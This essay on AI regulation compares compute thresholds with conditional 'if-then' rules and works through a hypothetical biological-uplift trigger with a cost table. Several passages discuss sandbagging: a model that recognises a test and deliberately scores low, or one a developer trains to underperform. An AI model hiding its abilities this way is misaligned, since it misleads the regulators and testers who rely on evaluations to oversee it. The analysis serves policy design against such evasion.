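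The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not. Officials can therefore correct a mistake about one model without changing the rule for the others. CSIS notes that California legislators considered a weaker mechanism for SB 53. The state's attorney general would have reported to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, but bringing those developers under the law would have required a new statute. Legislators dropped this provision, although Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones.

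Updating a law's computing threshold can greatly change how many models it covers. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, and about fifteen trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Lowering California's threshold from 10²⁶ to Europe's 10²⁵ would raise the number of models above it from three to about eighteen, though developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less would still be exempt from the heaviest duties. The true numbers may be higher because companies often keep their training figures secret.

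The power to change the definition is a lot to give an agency, and companies will lobby over it. They also need to know before an expensive training run whether the law will cover the resulting model. Frequent changes to the definition keep the law current but make planning harder, so a fixed notice period is a sensible compromise. In the United States, Congress would also need to grant the power explicitly, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

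An agency can update only the terms that legislators let it change. The European Commission reviews the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year. It can add high-risk uses itself, but the EU needed a new law in 2026 to ban more practices. After DeepSeek's success, an early version of New York's RAISE Act covered models made by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. If developers had found another way to make small models powerful, a new threshold would not have brought those models under the law. Legislators removed the reference to distillation before the bill became law.

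### Conditional rules

A conditional rule takes effect after a specified event, whereas a law with a delayed start, which *The Innovation State* (2015) calls a sunrise clause, takes effect on a set date. The EU had to choose between them when it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Commission proposed starting the duties some months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so that companies would know when to comply.

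Conditional rules are common in other fields. Since 1970 a federal law has automatically extended unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high and has risen compared with the previous two years. No company can easily manipulate those figures, but the trigger still failed after the 2008 recession. Unemployment stayed high for so long that it no longer counted as having risen, and some states were about to lose the extra benefits while many people were still out of work. In 2010 Congress let states compare the figures with those of three years earlier.

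Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments for AI in 2023, explained them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer or regulator names a "tripwire" capability and the safeguards that must be in place if a model has it. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays the model. People who expect the capability next year and people who think it will never arrive can both accept this, because the second group expects it to require little more than the tests. In 2024, Karnofsky thought it was too early to require developers to follow particular commitments, but said regulation might be possible in about two years.

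That time has passed, and the triggers in force mostly measure computing power and revenue instead of what a model can do. SB 53 is the main exception, though an indirect one. It requires large developers to publish the capability thresholds they use and the safeguards that follow, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for breaking their own framework. The state therefore enforces an if-then rule, but the company chooses both the threshold and the safeguards. The June 2026 executive order also relied on tests of what models can do, but only for a voluntary scheme.

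### One trigger from start to finish

Suppose Congress wanted to turn Karnofsky's main example, AI advice on biological weapons, into a binding rule. It might choose the following:

- **Capability:** the model gives a malicious novice more than a 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.
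- **Test:** 100 novices use the model while they attempt harmless laboratory tasks that are about as difficult as the real ones. Another 100 do so without it, to show how much the model adds.
- **Score:** the trigger occurs if at least 10 of the 100 people using the model succeed.
- **Decision-maker:** the federal testing centre publishes the result, and the rule takes effect 14 days later unless the Commerce Secretary gives written reasons to stop it.
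- **Consequence:** the developer may offer the model only with safeguards that expert testers cannot break, must protect the weights from theft, and may not publish them.

The first problem with a trigger based on a test score is that scores vary by chance. If the threshold is 10 successes in 100 attempts, a model whose true success rate is exactly 10% will fall short about 45% of the time. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the rule takes effect when a model comes near the tripwire. Lowering the threshold to 5 successes reduces the chance of missing the 10% model to about 2%, but a much safer model with a 3% success rate would then set off the trigger 18% of the time.

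In the base example, suppose that the dangerous model is at 10% and the harmless one at 3%. The trial costs 1, and any danger it misses comes to light one period later, after 20 of harm:

| Trigger | Dangerous model missed | False alarm | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 successes | 45% | Under 1% | 4.8 |
| 5 successes | 2% | 18% | 4.6 |
| 5 successes, but the dangerous model holds back and scores like the harmless one | 82% | 18% | 7.7 |

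Waiting costs 6, which is more than the trigger costs with either test in which the model does not hide its ability. If the model recognises the test and hides its ability, the trigger costs more than waiting, because the government has paid for a trial that yields no information. But if legislators have only an even chance of passing a rule later, waiting costs 13, and the trigger costs less even when the model hides its ability. A conditional rule needs no second vote, which may be its greatest advantage.

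A slow trial can do as much damage as a misleading one. If a trial always identifies danger correctly but its result arrives one period late, the expected loss is 7, which is 6 from waiting plus 1 for the trial. Recruiting 200 people and watching them work in a laboratory could easily take six months. Anthropic released Mythos 5 about two months after the first Mythos, so the result might describe a model that customers had already stopped using. If a developer had published the weights in the meantime, a rule triggered by the result could no longer keep them private.

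Regulators could use a faster test, such as a set of questions about biology. Karnofsky notes that a model that does badly on easy questions probably can't replace an expert, but one that does well may still be little help in a laboratory. As models improve, more of them do well on the faster test and need the slower one. A model can also become more dangerous after either test if someone gives it better tools or trains it further.

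The requirement that takes effect when the rule is triggered might be impossible to meet. If Anthropic is right that no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks, a rule requiring unbreakable safeguards is in practice a ban. Congress would have to specify how much effort the safeguards must withstand, such as a month of attempts by a specialist team. It would also have to give the testing centre the power to demand access to models.

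### Vague triggers, precise triggers and political credit

Leicht thinks conditional rules look elegant in theory but work very badly in practice. A vague trigger, such as the judgement of an expert panel, leaves companies unsure when the law will apply. Developers can manipulate a precise trigger by training a model to do well on a test or to do deliberately badly. He concluded in July 2025 that the leading tests were not good enough to prevent this.

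The worked example supports him on precise triggers, though some cheating is easier to prevent. The testing centre can keep the tasks secret and change them for each model, and whistleblower protection makes it riskier for a company to order poor performance. Neither helps much if the model can recognise the test. A statute could deal with that by reversing the burden of proof, so that above a certain amount of computing, safeguards apply until the developer shows they are unnecessary. This trigger would come earlier but produce more false alarms. That is reasonable for protecting weights from theft, since a leak is permanent, but harder to defend for keeping a useful product off the market.

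Vagueness also causes problems when a trigger has no legal force. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive its users, and argues that models have since met or nearly met them. Developers did not pause. Those imaginary triggers bound nobody, and a careful drafter might have chosen narrower ones. But the example shows why a decision-maker needs the triggering score to be published before the result arrives, while it is still hard to know whom it will inconvenience.

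Leicht's other objection, a political one, is that voters reward legislators for solving a problem they can see, and a conditional rule may do nothing visible for years. He thinks such rules therefore suit policymaking that gets little public attention but become unattractive once AI is a prominent issue. The unemployment law only partly answers this objection, because its trigger gives money to voters, whereas an AI trigger imposes requirements on a few companies. Karnofsky's argument about compromise is more useful here. Although a conditional rule gives legislators less to take credit for, companies that believe their models are safe should also resist it less.

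Legislators can get some of the credit back by adding a duty that starts at once, such as requiring developers to submit their models for testing. The law's sponsors then have something to show voters, and the testing centre can find the faults in its trial while the models are still harmless, rather than risk running its first full trial on the first dangerous model.
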